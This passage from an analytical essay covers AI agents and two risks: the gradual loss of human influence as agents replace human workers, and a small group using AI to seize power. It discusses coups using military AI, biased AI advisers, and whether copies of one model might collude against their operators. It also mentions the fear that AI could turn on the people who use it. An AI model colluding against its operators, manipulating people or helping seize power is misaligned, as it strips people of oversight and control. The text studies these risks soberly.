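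Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of language models formed shared conventions and collective biases without a common controller. In another experiment they cite, agents told to think about what the others might do settled into stable, complementary roles. These experiments suggest that agents can coordinate without a leader, but not that copies of one model would work together against their operators or clients.

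### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control without a sudden takeover or any single powerful agent. Economies, governments and cultures, they argue, serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and cooperation. If AI replaces people in these functions, institutions may gradually stop responding to human needs. Each company might have good reasons to replace its employees with agents, even if the combined effect is bad for nearly everyone.

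Reputation-weighted allocation could speed up people's loss of influence where they compete with AI agents for the same jobs. As agents win more of the work, they collect more of the ratings, and human workers with few ratings struggle to win the jobs that would earn them more. But the argument doesn't depend on the allocation rule, because people would lose the same influence if a platform assigned every job to a randomly chosen AI agent.

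One reply is that people would still own the AI systems, collect the profits, and could use AI to help them invest. This is more reassuring for people who have capital than for those who live on wages. Another reply is that people could still vote. 80,000 Hours argues that elections might become too slow to matter if AI changes society very quickly. It also points out that governments now have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and productive workers pay taxes. If AI companies provided most of the revenue, that reason would largely disappear.

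### Power in the hands of a few people

Despite that overlap, 80,000 Hours is mainly concerned about a small group of people controlling very capable AI. It describes three routes that could reinforce each other:

- The group could seize power directly, for example by using military AI systems in a coup.
- It could become so rich that existing institutions no longer constrain it.
- It could interfere with other people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it, for example through biased AI advisers.

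Only the second route depends mainly on a growing share of income, so it is closest to the loop between reputation and resources. It would require a far larger share than any company has today. According to 80,000 Hours, no company currently earns as much as 1% of the world's income. If a company started with 1% and grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would need about 20 years to reach half. At 10% a year, it would need about 70 years (original calculations). Competitors, regulators and other countries would have that time to respond.

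80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration of power likely enough to be very concerning but far from certain. AI might turn out less powerful than expected, competitors might keep up with the leader, or governments might redistribute the gains. Most people who are powerful today would lose out if a small group took control, so they have reason to resist. People who want power might avoid using AI to get it if they fear that the AI would turn on them.

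The two concerns call for different remedies. Spreading work over more operators would make it harder for a few people to take control, but it would do little about gradual disempowerment, because a thousand small companies run entirely by AI agents would have no more need for human workers than one large one.
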